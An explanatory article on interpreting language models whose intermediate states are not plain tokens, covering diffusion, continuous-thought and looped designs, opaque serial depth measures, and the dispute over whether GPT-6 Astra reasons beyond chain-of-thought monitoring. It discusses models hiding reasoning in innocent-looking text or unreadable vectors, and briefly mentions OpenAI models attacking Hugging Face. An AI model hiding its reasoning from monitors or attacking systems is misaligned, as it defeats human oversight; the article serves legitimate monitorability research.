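# Interpretability methods that rely on discrete intermediate tokens, and what happens to them in models without such tokens

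## How language models pass information from one step to the next

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, much of that study relies on the fact that these models produce text on the way to an answer and then take that text back in as input. A model working on an arithmetic problem, for example, writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. People can read the steps, change one to see whether the answer changes, or cut the text off halfway and have the model finish it again. Even methods that examine the numbers inside the network mostly start by choosing a word in the text and examining the numbers at that position.

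Standard language models pass a word from one step to the next, but several newer designs work differently. Text diffusion models repeatedly revise a whole block of words at once until it stops changing. Other models pass a list of numbers between steps instead of a word. Whether a given interpretability method still works in these models depends on what passes between steps and in what form, so this section explains that first.

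### Inside one step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. DiffusionGemma, an open text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to its model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*. A network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned during training. The embeddings form a table, usually written W_E, with one row per token.

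The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (30 in DiffusionGemma). Each layer takes in one vector per position in the text and outputs one vector per position. These vectors are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

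Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its own vector. It compares its query with the keys of other positions and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well their keys match its query. A standard model adds a causal mask, which hides later positions, so position 10 can draw only on positions 1 to 10. Without the mask, attention is bidirectional and any position can draw on any other.

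Language models of every kind compute with continuous values inside their layers. Sander Dieleman points out in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that autoregressive networks process real-valued vectors internally, just as diffusion networks do. The designs differ in what they send to the next step after the last layer.

### What an autoregressive model leaves behind

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, from left to right. In symbols, it breaks the probability of a text x into a product:

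p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

To generate text, the model runs the text so far through its layers to compute a probability for each possible next token, samples one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

Information reaches the next step through the new token and through attention, which lets later positions use the keys and values already computed at earlier positions and stored in the KV cache. Attention carries far more numbers than the token does, but only from lower layers to higher ones. An activation at layer 10 can feed layer 11 and above at later positions, but not layer 3. A result from the top layers can therefore return to the bottom layers only through the choice of a token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to hope that chains of thought are informative, since long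 serial chains of computation in current models must pass through the written text.

The trace that such a model leaves has four properties, and interpretability methods use all of them.

- It is readable. Each token is a piece of ordinary text, which a person or another model can read.
- It is permanent. Once the model has written a token, nothing changes it.
- It is ordered. Each token depends only on the tokens before it.
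- It is restartable. The text up to any point is all that the model needs in order to continue from that point, exactly as it would have continued the first time.

Readability is the weakest of these claims, since it means only that the chain of thought is made of recognizable words. Those words can still misdescribe the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call this problem unfaithfulness, and Engels and colleagues count it among the known limits of monitoring.

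The model does not revise tokens once it has generated them, so the finished text contains every token it produced. It also generates them in order, so someone explaining token 50 can limit the search for causes to the prompt and the 49 earlier tokens.

A researcher can restart a language model from its text alone, because the keys and values in the KV cache are a fixed function of that text. If the researcher discards them and feeds the text in again, the model computes the same keys and values, and so the same next-token probabilities, up to rounding in the hardware. This lets a researcher cut a chain of thought after, say, its fourth sentence, generate a hundred new continuations and treat them as a fair sample of what the model could have written from there.

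### Filling in blanks

Text diffusion models learn to repair text that has been damaged by varying amounts, from slightly to completely. To generate text, a model starts from a fully damaged text and repairs it over a number of denoising steps. The two main kinds of text diffusion model damage text differently, and this difference matters a good deal for anyone who wants to read the intermediate states.

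Masked diffusion corrupts text by replacing tokens with a special mask token. The best-known example is LLaDA (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. During training they drew a number t between 0 and 1, masked each token with probability t, and had the network predict the masked tokens from the rest. The network has no causal attention mask, so it uses context on both sides of each masked token.

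Generation starts with a response made entirely of blanks. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and turns the others back into blanks. To go from noise level t to a lower level s, the sampler blanks a fraction s/t of the new predictions. With eight positions and four steps, the network first predicts all eight tokens, and the sampler blanks six of them (s/t = 0.75) and keeps two. At the next step the network predicts the six missing tokens, and the sampler blanks four (s/t = 2/3) and keeps two more. This continues until no blanks remain. Choosing which predictions to blank at random would match the theory, but Nie and colleagues also tried blanking those with the lowest confidence, so that words that are easy to predict are filled in early, wherever they are in the response.

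In the equations for LLaDA, a token that is still unmasked after one step keeps its value in all later steps with probability one. The trace of a masked diffusion model is therefore permanent, and it is readable because a partly filled text is still text. It is also restartable, in a slightly different sense. The network's prediction depends only on the current partly filled text, and Nie and colleagues show that it does not even need the noise level as an input. Generation can resume from a saved partial text, given the schedule for the remaining steps.

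Masked diffusion models can fill in tokens out of left-to-right order, so the token at position 3 may depend on a token at position 7 that the model filled in earlier. The finished text does not show which came first. To find out, a researcher has to save the canvases (the blocks of positions under revision) as the model fills them.

In an autoregressive model, "the activation at token 40, layer 12" refers to one vector. LLaDA recomputes the vectors at every position at every step, because each newly filled blank changes the context for every other position. In LLaDA, the same phrase therefore refers to one vector for each step.

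Dream, another masked diffusion model, has 7 billion parameters. Its developers initialized it with the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoregressive model (*Masks Can Be Distracting*, 2025). An autoregressive model learns to predict the next token from the activation at each position, and *Dream 7B* (2025) explains that the developers kept this arrangement. The activation at position i predicts the token at i + 1, even when the blank is in the middle of a sentence. To see what Dream will put in a blank, a researcher therefore has to inspect the activation one position to the left.

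Keeping a token fixed once it is placed is a design choice, and developers have started to drop it. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added an editing rule to the LLaDA family. The sampler fills a blank when the network's most probable token for it has a probability above one threshold. It also replaces a token already in place when the most probable token is a different one with a probability above a second threshold. The rule is meant to speed up generation, since the model can produce a rough draft and correct it later. An optional setting extends the corrections to blocks of text that the model had already finished.

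### Starting from random words

DiffusionGemma's noise consists of real tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary rather than blanks, so a canvas at the start of generation is 256 unrelated words and word fragments. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives the reason: a masked model locks in each word as it goes, whereas a model that has learned to treat any word as possible noise can keep correcting all of them. Random tokens make the intermediate states harder to read, however, because they aren't visibly marked as noise the way blanks are.

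The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by further training Gemma 4 26B A4B, a finished autoregressive model, to repair noisy blocks. This further training used less than a tenth as many tokens as the original model's training. The resulting model generates around 20 tokens per pass through its layers, compared with one in plain autoregressive generation. It still writes a chain of thought before its answer when asked to.

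1. The model runs the prompt through its layers once, with causal attention, and stores the keys and values.
2. The sampler fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and sets a self-conditioning vector at each position to zero.
3. A small network transforms each self-conditioning vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token at that position. The sums go through all the layers. Attention within the canvas is bidirectional, and canvas positions can also draw on the stored prompt. Out come logits for all 256 positions.
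4. The sampler divides the logits by a temperature and applies softmax. From the resulting probabilities it computes a new self-conditioning vector for each position and draws a candidate token for each position.
5. It keeps the candidates at the positions where the model is most certain and overwrites all the others with fresh random tokens. Then it returns to item 3.
6. The loop ends after 48 passes, or sooner if the model has become confident across the whole canvas and its top-scoring tokens match those of the pass before. About 12 passes is the average. The output is the top-scoring token at each position on the last pass.
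7. The model runs the finished canvas through its layers with causal attention, adds the keys and values to the store as if the canvas had been part of the prompt, and begins a new canvas.

Two parts of this loop need a closer look: the vector in item 4 and the rule in item 5.

The self-conditioning vectors exist because an ordinary diffusion sampler is wasteful. As Dieleman explains in *Continuous diffusion language models*, each step looks at the current canvas and predicts the clean text from nothing, even when the previous step had reached almost the same prediction. Self-conditioning hands the earlier prediction on. In DiffusionGemma the formula, for the whole canvas at once, is

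S = softmax(logits / temperature) · W_E

which Engels and colleagues call a soft embedding. Each row of S is an average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. Suppose that at some position the model gives "river" a probability of 0.7 and "lake" 0.3. Dividing the logits by 0.8, the temperature at the first step, sharpens this to about 0.74 and 0.26, and the self-conditioning vector is 0.74 times the embedding of "river" plus 0.26 times the embedding of "lake". (The temperature falls in a straight line towards 0.4 over the full 48 steps. A canvas that stops after the average 12 never gets below about 0.71.)

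The canvas can hold only one token at that position, but the vector keeps the probabilities of both candidates, even when the sampler has just overwritten the position with a random token. The vectors may therefore contain a well-formed guess at the answer when the canvas looks like gibberish to a reader. A later section covers experiments on what those vectors contain and how much of them the model needs.

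The selection rule solves a different problem, which is that the sampler draws all 256 candidates independently, so two positions that ought to agree may not. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both likely, separate draws can produce "New Angeles". Independent draws do no harm at positions where the model is nearly certain. The sampler measures certainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

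The sampler ranks the positions from lowest to highest entropy and, starting from the lowest, keeps as many as it can while the sum of their entropies, minus the largest, is at most 0.1. For example, if four positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.5, the first three sum to 0.12, or 0.05 without the largest, which is within the bound. All four sum to 0.62, or 0.12 without the largest, which is over the bound. The sampler therefore keeps the first three candidates and replaces the fourth with a random token.

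The rule subtracts the largest entropy because the information that a group of tokens share, which independent draws ignore, can never exceed the sum of their entropies minus the largest one. The rule therefore limits the error that independent draws can introduce. The sampler always keeps at least one position, however uncertain, because with a single position the subtraction leaves zero. The limit is strict. If every position on the canvas had one token at 99% and another at 1%, each would have an entropy of about 0.056 (using natural logarithms), and the sampler would keep only two of the 256. DiffusionGemma is still fast because, after a few steps, the entropy at most positions is close to zero.

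The sampler ranks all positions again at each step, so a token it kept on the fifth pass can be gone on the sixth.

Within a canvas, DiffusionGemma's trace is neither permanent nor ordered, and only the tokens in it are readable as text. To resume from the middle of a canvas, a researcher has to restore those tokens, the 256 self-conditioning vectors, the step number (which sets the temperature) and the stored prompt. Dieleman describes plain diffusion sampling as stateless, meaning that the visible canvas is the entire state. Self-conditioning adds state beyond the canvas, but he says nearly everyone who builds diffusion models on continuous embeddings uses it because it improves the output so much.

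The four properties return between canvases. A finished canvas is ordinary text that the model never revises, and it depends only on the prompt and earlier canvases. The next canvas starts from random tokens and zeroed vectors, so the text alone is enough to restart from any boundary. DiffusionGemma is therefore autoregressive over blocks of 256 tokens, each somewhat under 200 words of English. How much the change of architecture matters depends on the length of the output, because a short answer may fit in a single canvas, while a long chain of thought regains the four properties at each of many boundaries.

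The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that DiffusionGemma's final weights still run in the original Gemma 4 architecture, generating one token at a time with causal attention. In that mode the model scores between ordinary Gemma 4 and its own diffusion mode. Researchers can therefore change how the model generates while holding its weights fixed, which is rarely possible when comparing architectures.

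### Vectors in place of tokens

A continuous-thought model works from left to right, as an autoregressive model does, but its intermediate steps don't produce tokens. An autoregressive model chooses a token and feeds its embedding back in, while a continuous-thought model feeds the activation it has just computed back into the first layer. It does this for some number of steps and then switches to producing text. Engels and colleagues give Coconut and CODI as examples. CODI was trained to compress a written chain of thought into such vectors. The vectors still form a permanent, ordered trace, since each one depends only on what came before and is never revised, but the trace is no longer readable.

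Restarting the model yields nothing new before it starts to write. The network computes its activations without randomness, so running the same prompt again produces the same vectors, and there is no sentence at which to cut and no alternative continuation to sample. A later section covers what researchers have been able to read from these vectors.

Continuous text diffusion models add noise to embeddings and turn the result into tokens only at the end, so their intermediate states contain no tokens. Dieleman recounts that researchers tried this approach widely in 2022, that new work nearly stopped after 2023, and that interest returned strongly in 2026, largely because these models are easier to compress into a few steps. Almost everything known about interpreting text diffusion models concerns discrete ones, and would need to be rechecked if continuous models became the standard.

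Looped models still emit tokens, but they run the same layers several times before each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters whose central block can run any number of times. Extra passes improved its results, especially in mathematics and coding. Nanbeige 4.2, a released 3-billion-parameter model, sends each token through its 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 44-layer network but stores half the weights.

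Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, used that example to answer press reports that OpenAI's Astra is a looped model and that looping hides its reasoning. He argues that running layers again adds computation before the next token, just as having more layers would, and does not by itself remove the chain of thought. He grants that a model with more computation per token may need to write fewer tokens to reach an answer. The tokens that a looped model writes keep all four properties, although more computation happens between them.

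| | Readable | Permanent | Ordered | Restartable from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Masked diffusion (LLaDA, Dream) | yes | yes | no | yes, from a saved canvas |
| Masked diffusion with editing (LLaDA2.1) | yes | no | no | yes, from a saved canvas |
| DiffusionGemma, within a canvas | tokens only | no | no | no |
| DiffusionGemma, between canvases | yes | yes | yes | yes |
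| Continuous thought | no | yes | yes | only from before the vectors begin |
| Looped | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Two kinds of transparency

Engels and colleagues separate two questions that the table combines. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of a model's intermediate state. Algorithmic transparency is whether those snapshots are enough to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output. LLaDA is an example of how the two can differ. Every state between its steps is a partly filled text, so its snapshots are as easy to read as any autoregressive model's. It is harder to work out which filled positions led the network to fill the next one, because the candidates lie on both sides and several tokens may be filled in at once.

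An autoregressive trace helps somewhat with both reading a model's intermediate states and working out how they influence one another. Its snapshots are text, and each token can be influenced only by earlier ones, though the trace doesn't show which earlier tokens mattered. DiffusionGemma provides less help with both problems. Its snapshots include vectors, and even if every vector could be translated into plain words, any position could still have influenced any other at every step. Engels and colleagues therefore consider working out the algorithm the harder problem, and they present their case studies as a beginning.

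Variable transparency is easy to confuse with algorithmic transparency. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites work by Engels and colleagues for the claim that the self-conditioning vectors map onto readable tokens and that this preserves the model's "algorithmic transparency". But such a mapping is evidence that the intermediate states are readable, which is variable transparency. How the model gets from one state to the next has to be established separately.

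Snapshots are also less useful the further apart they are. Researchers measure this distance as opaque serial depth. In DiffusionGemma, the nearest legible states can be up to 48 passes through the network apart if the vectors between denoising steps count as unreadable, but only one pass apart if those vectors count as readable.

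## Measuring the computation between readable states

The number of passes through the network only roughly measures how much a model can compute between two readable states. One pass through 60 layers has more sequential steps than one pass through 20, and a looped model may run the same layers twice or thirty times before it emits a token. Opaque serial depth instead counts elementary operations along the longest unreadable path. This measure came from an argument about why chains of thought are informative.

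### Why long reasoning has to pass through tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from attention layers. In a transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the choice of a token. Between one token and the next, a path through a 30-layer model is therefore at most 30 layers long, however long the text is.

Suppose a task consists of 100 operations, each of which takes one layer and needs the result of the one before. A 30-layer model needs at least four passes to finish, and the tokens it writes have to carry its progress from one pass to the next. A longer prompt wouldn't help, because extra positions let the model do more operations in parallel, not in sequence. If the 100 operations were independent, the model could do them all in a single pass.

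This shows that the tokens must carry intermediate results, but not that people can recognize those results. A model could in principle hide them in innocent-looking text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore rely on a second premise, which they call the natural language prior. A model that learned to predict human writing will probably use words in its chain of thought roughly as people use them. They accept that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also shapes the chain of thought and could weaken the prior if developers scaled it up far enough.

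Complexity theory, the study of how many steps a problem requires, supports the first premise. Shallow circuits can compute anything that a shallow transformer can compute in one pass. Most complexity theorists also believe that some problems have no shallow circuits even though an ordinary computer can solve them reasonably fast. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty. These results apply as problems grow without limit, so they can't be used to determine the size at which a particular task becomes too long for a particular model.

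### Counting operations

Layers are a poor unit for measuring depth because the term has no strict definition. An attention layer involves more sequential steps than a simple multiplication, and a normalization step may or may not count as a separate layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead.

A circuit in this sense is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers travel along wires into gates, and each gate performs one simple operation. It can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or it can apply a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Many different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest one:

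Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

The circuits must also be of reasonable size, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as polynomial in the number of network parameters. Without that limit, a huge lookup table of every possible input and its output would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers write down a circuit that works and report its depth. All the figures below are therefore upper bounds on the minimum depth.

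Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. After each hidden layer, the network applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (one operation) and applies ReLU (one more). The four neurons work in parallel, so the layer contributes 2.
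- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs by four weights at the same time (1), adds the four products and applies ReLU (1). Gates add only two numbers at a time, so the network adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums, which takes 2. The layer contributes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which contributes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight neurons would raise it only to 11, since adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds instead of two. Inserting a third hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, so extra width raises this measure much less than extra layers do.

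Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same logic to Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model from Google with 26 layers. They calculate a depth of 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The 8 is there because four layers attend to the whole text and each adds up numbers across it twice. At the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, the depth is 4,490, and doubling the length would add only 8. The largest model in the family, with 62 layers, has a depth of 11,662. The researchers also released a program that calculates bounds directly from a model's code, and its figures are about 28% higher than their hand calculations.

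Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point in the circuit and the next. The researcher chooses which points count as interpretable, always including the original input and the final output. If every token counts as interpretable, a 10,000-token chain of thought has the same opaque serial depth as its deepest single pass.

The table gives results for different designs. L is the number of layers, D the number of values in each activation, T the length of the text and C the size of the canvas. O(…) means the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

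| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | O(L · (log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) · log D) |
| Continuous thought, R unreadable vectors | O(R · L · (log T + log D)) |
| Text diffusion, readable between steps | O(L · (log T + log D + log C)) |
| Text diffusion, K steps, unreadable between steps | O(K · L · (log T + log D + log C)) |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

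A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each position to the next without attention, so an unreadable path can run along the whole text. Doubling the length of a long text roughly doubles the network's opaque serial depth, whereas in a transformer it adds one round to each sum over the text. A continuous-thought model is deeper still, because it sends each vector back through the whole stack of layers. With 1,000 such vectors, its opaque serial depth is about 1,000 times that of a single pass.

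Circuit depth is a property of the function a model computes rather than the program that computes it, so the way developers run a model can be misleading. Mamba, an alternative to attention, normally updates a hidden state one token at a time. But a parallel calculation can produce the same outputs, so Mamba's circuit depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

### Two figures for DiffusionGemma

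Engels and colleagues applied the program to DiffusionGemma and to Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model that Google DeepMind converted into it, both with a context of 256,000 tokens. The autoregressive model has an opaque serial depth of at most 21,235. The bound for DiffusionGemma is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if the state it passes between denoising steps is unreadable, and 23,571 (1.1 times as high) if that state is readable.

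The higher figure assumes that the sampler uses all 48 denoising steps, but it normally stops early. Engels and colleagues say that 12 to 16 steps is typical. Their two figures differ by 584,445, which is exactly 47 times 12,435, so each step after the first adds 12,435. A canvas that takes 12 steps has a depth of about 160,000, and one that takes 16 steps has a depth of about 210,000. That is still roughly 8 to 10 times the figure for Gemma 4. A longer answer doesn't increase this ratio, because every finished canvas is ordinary text and the count starts again.

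The ratios are imprecise because each is one upper bound divided by another. Gemma 4 26B A4B and DiffusionGemma are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. To run these models efficiently, the software sorts tokens by expert and later restores their order. The program counts this sorting as depth, although it doesn't affect the result. This may be why Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without experts, has a lower figure of 13,750. The sorting inflates the figures for both mixture-of-experts models, but not necessarily by the same proportion.

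### Readability is an assumption

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth falls from 608,016 to 23,571 if the state between steps is labeled readable, with no change to the model. The calculation takes that label as given, so a low result isn't evidence that the state is readable. Engels and colleagues call the argument for the lower figure "not airtight", and the next section covers the evidence they collected on whether the state is readable.

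Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide what to label as interpretable. The more direct way is to test whether people, or another model, can answer questions about the computation from the state alone. The other is to consider what training pushed the state to contain. States that training pushed to resemble human writing probably mean what they appear to mean, as long as training didn't also push hard for something else.

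On the second approach, Brown-Cohen and colleagues rate the intermediate states of text diffusion models as slightly more likely to be interpretable than the chains of thought of current reasoning models. Developers usually train diffusion models to repair a damaged text in a single denoising step. This training does not reward the model for storing information to use in a later step, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for any chain of thought that leads to the right answer. They warn that the argument would fail if developers trained a model over several consecutive denoising steps.

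They also point out that a readable state needn't explain how the model reached the next one. If a canvas contains "The answer is 8" after one step and "The answer is 7" after the next, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. A written chain of thought often includes the reason, because it imitates how people explain themselves. Opaque serial depth doesn't reflect this difference, because the canvas and the chain of thought count equally as readable.

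### A stricter standard

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted a version of the measure that developers could apply before training a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, first posted in September, replace the general idea of an interpretable point with what they call a natural-language-rooted node. The depth between such nodes is NLS depth. An output of a model has to meet these conditions to count as natural-language-rooted:

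- Pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to imitate existing material, must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code, images and audio count as well as text.
- The output must consist only of tokens that got their meaning from this training. New tokens with no link to human language don't qualify, and neither do vectors.
- Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

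Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not send error signals backwards through the tokens as if the tokens were continuous values. They think the other conditions already imply this, but they state it separately because adjusting an intermediate state directly to benefit later layers seems especially likely to make that state unreadable.

Under this standard, a model's NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because no one can know before training how garbled a chain of thought will become. They therefore recommend the measure as an addition to direct tests of monitorability, not a replacement.

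NLS depth also uses different gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can therefore do work that takes several in the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, while the earlier work gives 4,490, so figures from the two schemes can't be compared directly.

The two groups agree about masked diffusion. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens and blanks between steps, and Sheffield and colleagues accept those as natural-language-rooted. The NLS depth of such a model is therefore that of a single pass, however many steps it takes. Sheffield and colleagues are uneasy about this result because they expect diffusion models to reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, with intermediate states that may look garbled. They consider limiting how many tokens a model can produce in one pass. They would be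 comfortable with a sentence at a time and worried about 10,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether such a limit would allow a 256-token canvas.

Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as having high NLS depth because it passes continuous vectors alongside the tokens. They say the same of token superpositions, where an otherwise autoregressive model feeds back a probability-weighted average of several token embeddings instead of the embedding of one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, however, treat token superpositions as interpretable because they are still made of tokens and the technique leaves the model's training unchanged. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vector is a weighted average of the same form, which suggests that it would also be interpretable by their standard. Using the figures from Engels and colleagues, DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016 under the stricter standard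 and 23,571 under the more lenient one.

The disagreement is about whether knowing what went into a vector is enough to know what the model does with it. DiffusionGemma calculates each self-conditioning vector from its predictions for the text, and training pushed those predictions towards human writing. This supports Google DeepMind's view of what the vectors contain. But ordinary pre-training never gives a model a mixture of "river" and "lake" as input, and Sheffield and colleagues argue that such a mixture has no clear counterpart in language. DiffusionGemma had to learn to use these vectors during further training. The point about unchanged training therefore supports the lenient view less for DiffusionGemma than for token superpositions in an unmodified model.

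Experiments can test how DiffusionGemma uses the vectors. Sheffield and colleagues call the work by Engels and colleagues worthwhile, but they doubt that analyzing a model's internals can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect such analysis to work less well as models grow. Their standard therefore gives no credit for successful decoding. A developer can use it to choose a design before there is a model to decode, but it is less useful for describing a finished model that researchers have already examined.

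### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Both measures rest on the assumption that greater depth allows more hidden reasoning. A dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an imperfect test of that assumption because OpenAI has disclosed little about the model's design.

On September 1, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. The claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped develop NLS depth, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

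Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, reports that several experts expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on keeping chains of thought readable. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July.

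Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, but he called the technique fragile and said it was getting weaker for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

His statement neither confirms nor denies that Astra loops. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to the post. Kahn presents looping as a fact and paraphrases Pachocki and colleagues as saying that OpenAI had limited its use, but the words he quotes from Pachocki don't mention looping. Kahn also wrongly writes that a looped model's only text is its final answer. Such a model still writes a chain of thought, but not the result of each loop.

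Pachocki didn't explain how he measures depth, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't check the comparison. GPT-4 also may not be the right model to compare with. Sheffield and colleagues think it's plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They estimate that ordinary scaling doubles the depth of transformers only every three to four years.

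If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much closer to an ordinary transformer than to a model that reasons in vectors. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), Rauno Arike compares looping to adding layers, as Raschka does, and sees no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of the same depth. He guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

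Greenblatt objects to the reply that a looped model may be able to run more loops after training with little or no retraining, whereas an ordinary model can't gain layers. The looped model that Geiping and colleagues built could use 64 loops, twice as many as it averaged in training. According to a literature summary that Arike had an AI model write, later looped models have used fewer, with four in Ouro and two in the 20-billion-parameter Loopie. That would suggest that a small number of loops currently makes the best use of computing power, but Arike says he hasn't read most of the papers himself.

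Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubts that a limit on depth offers much protection unless it is very low. He bases this on conversations with experts on circuit complexity and says that a limit in the hundreds, presumably of layers, is no real limit. On this view, keeping a model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's would offer little protection, because GPT-4 may already be deep enough to do a good deal of reasoning without writing it out.

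### What Astra can do without writing

Researchers can also measure hidden reasoning more directly by making a model answer at once and seeing which problems it still solves. The developers of Think Fast, a set of benchmarks for this purpose, summarize a model's results as a time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), they put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They had measured 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for Astra, using only mathematics problems.

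The estimate for Astra depends on hypothetical benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 real benchmarks, so the set contained too few hard problems to show where it begins to fail. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added 10 hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks that take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Other assumptions about the missing benchmarks gave medians from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

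Think Fast also calculates a separate horizon for each benchmark where Astra's results varied enough to allow it. The median was only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as the overall figure for GPT-5.5. But that calculation leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra did best, so it probably understates the change.

Comparing the models on the same benchmarks requires no assumptions about missing tasks, and it shows a clear improvement. Without a chain of thought, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. On a task that requires following a chain of up to ten lookups, it scored 100%, compared with 63%. The gain on sudoku was smaller, from 25% to 31%. Astra had a different prompt, which helped it answer immediately, and only one attempt at each question instead of eight. The researchers don't think these differences affected the results much.

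Astra's silent reasoning looks more limited on questions that combine several facts. A small informal test used 24 prompts, many of them newly written so that a model was unlikely to have memorized the answers. One prompt required the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent predecessor, did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. A person who knew the facts could probably answer in under two minutes, so a 30-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra can silently do anything a person can do in half an hour.

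Astra can still do considerably more without writing than earlier OpenAI models could, even though its depth is supposedly within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth may still predict this ability. Arike, who worked on the Think Fast research, reports that among open models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model twice as deep as GPT-5.5 would have a horizon of about 19 minutes, and one three times as deep about 55 minutes. Both figures fall within the range estimated for Astra. Arike cautions that the data have several confounding factors, and he expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. But if the relationship holds even roughly, doubling a model's depth would lengthen its time horizon substantially.

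Looping might also help by giving a model more than one chance to retrieve a stored fact, a benefit that a count of operations doesn't measure. An ordinary transformer can't retrieve a fact stored in layer 10 if its computation first needs that fact at layer 40. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it could retrieve the fact on the next pass. This is only a hypothesis, and it would explain Astra's results only if Astra does loop.

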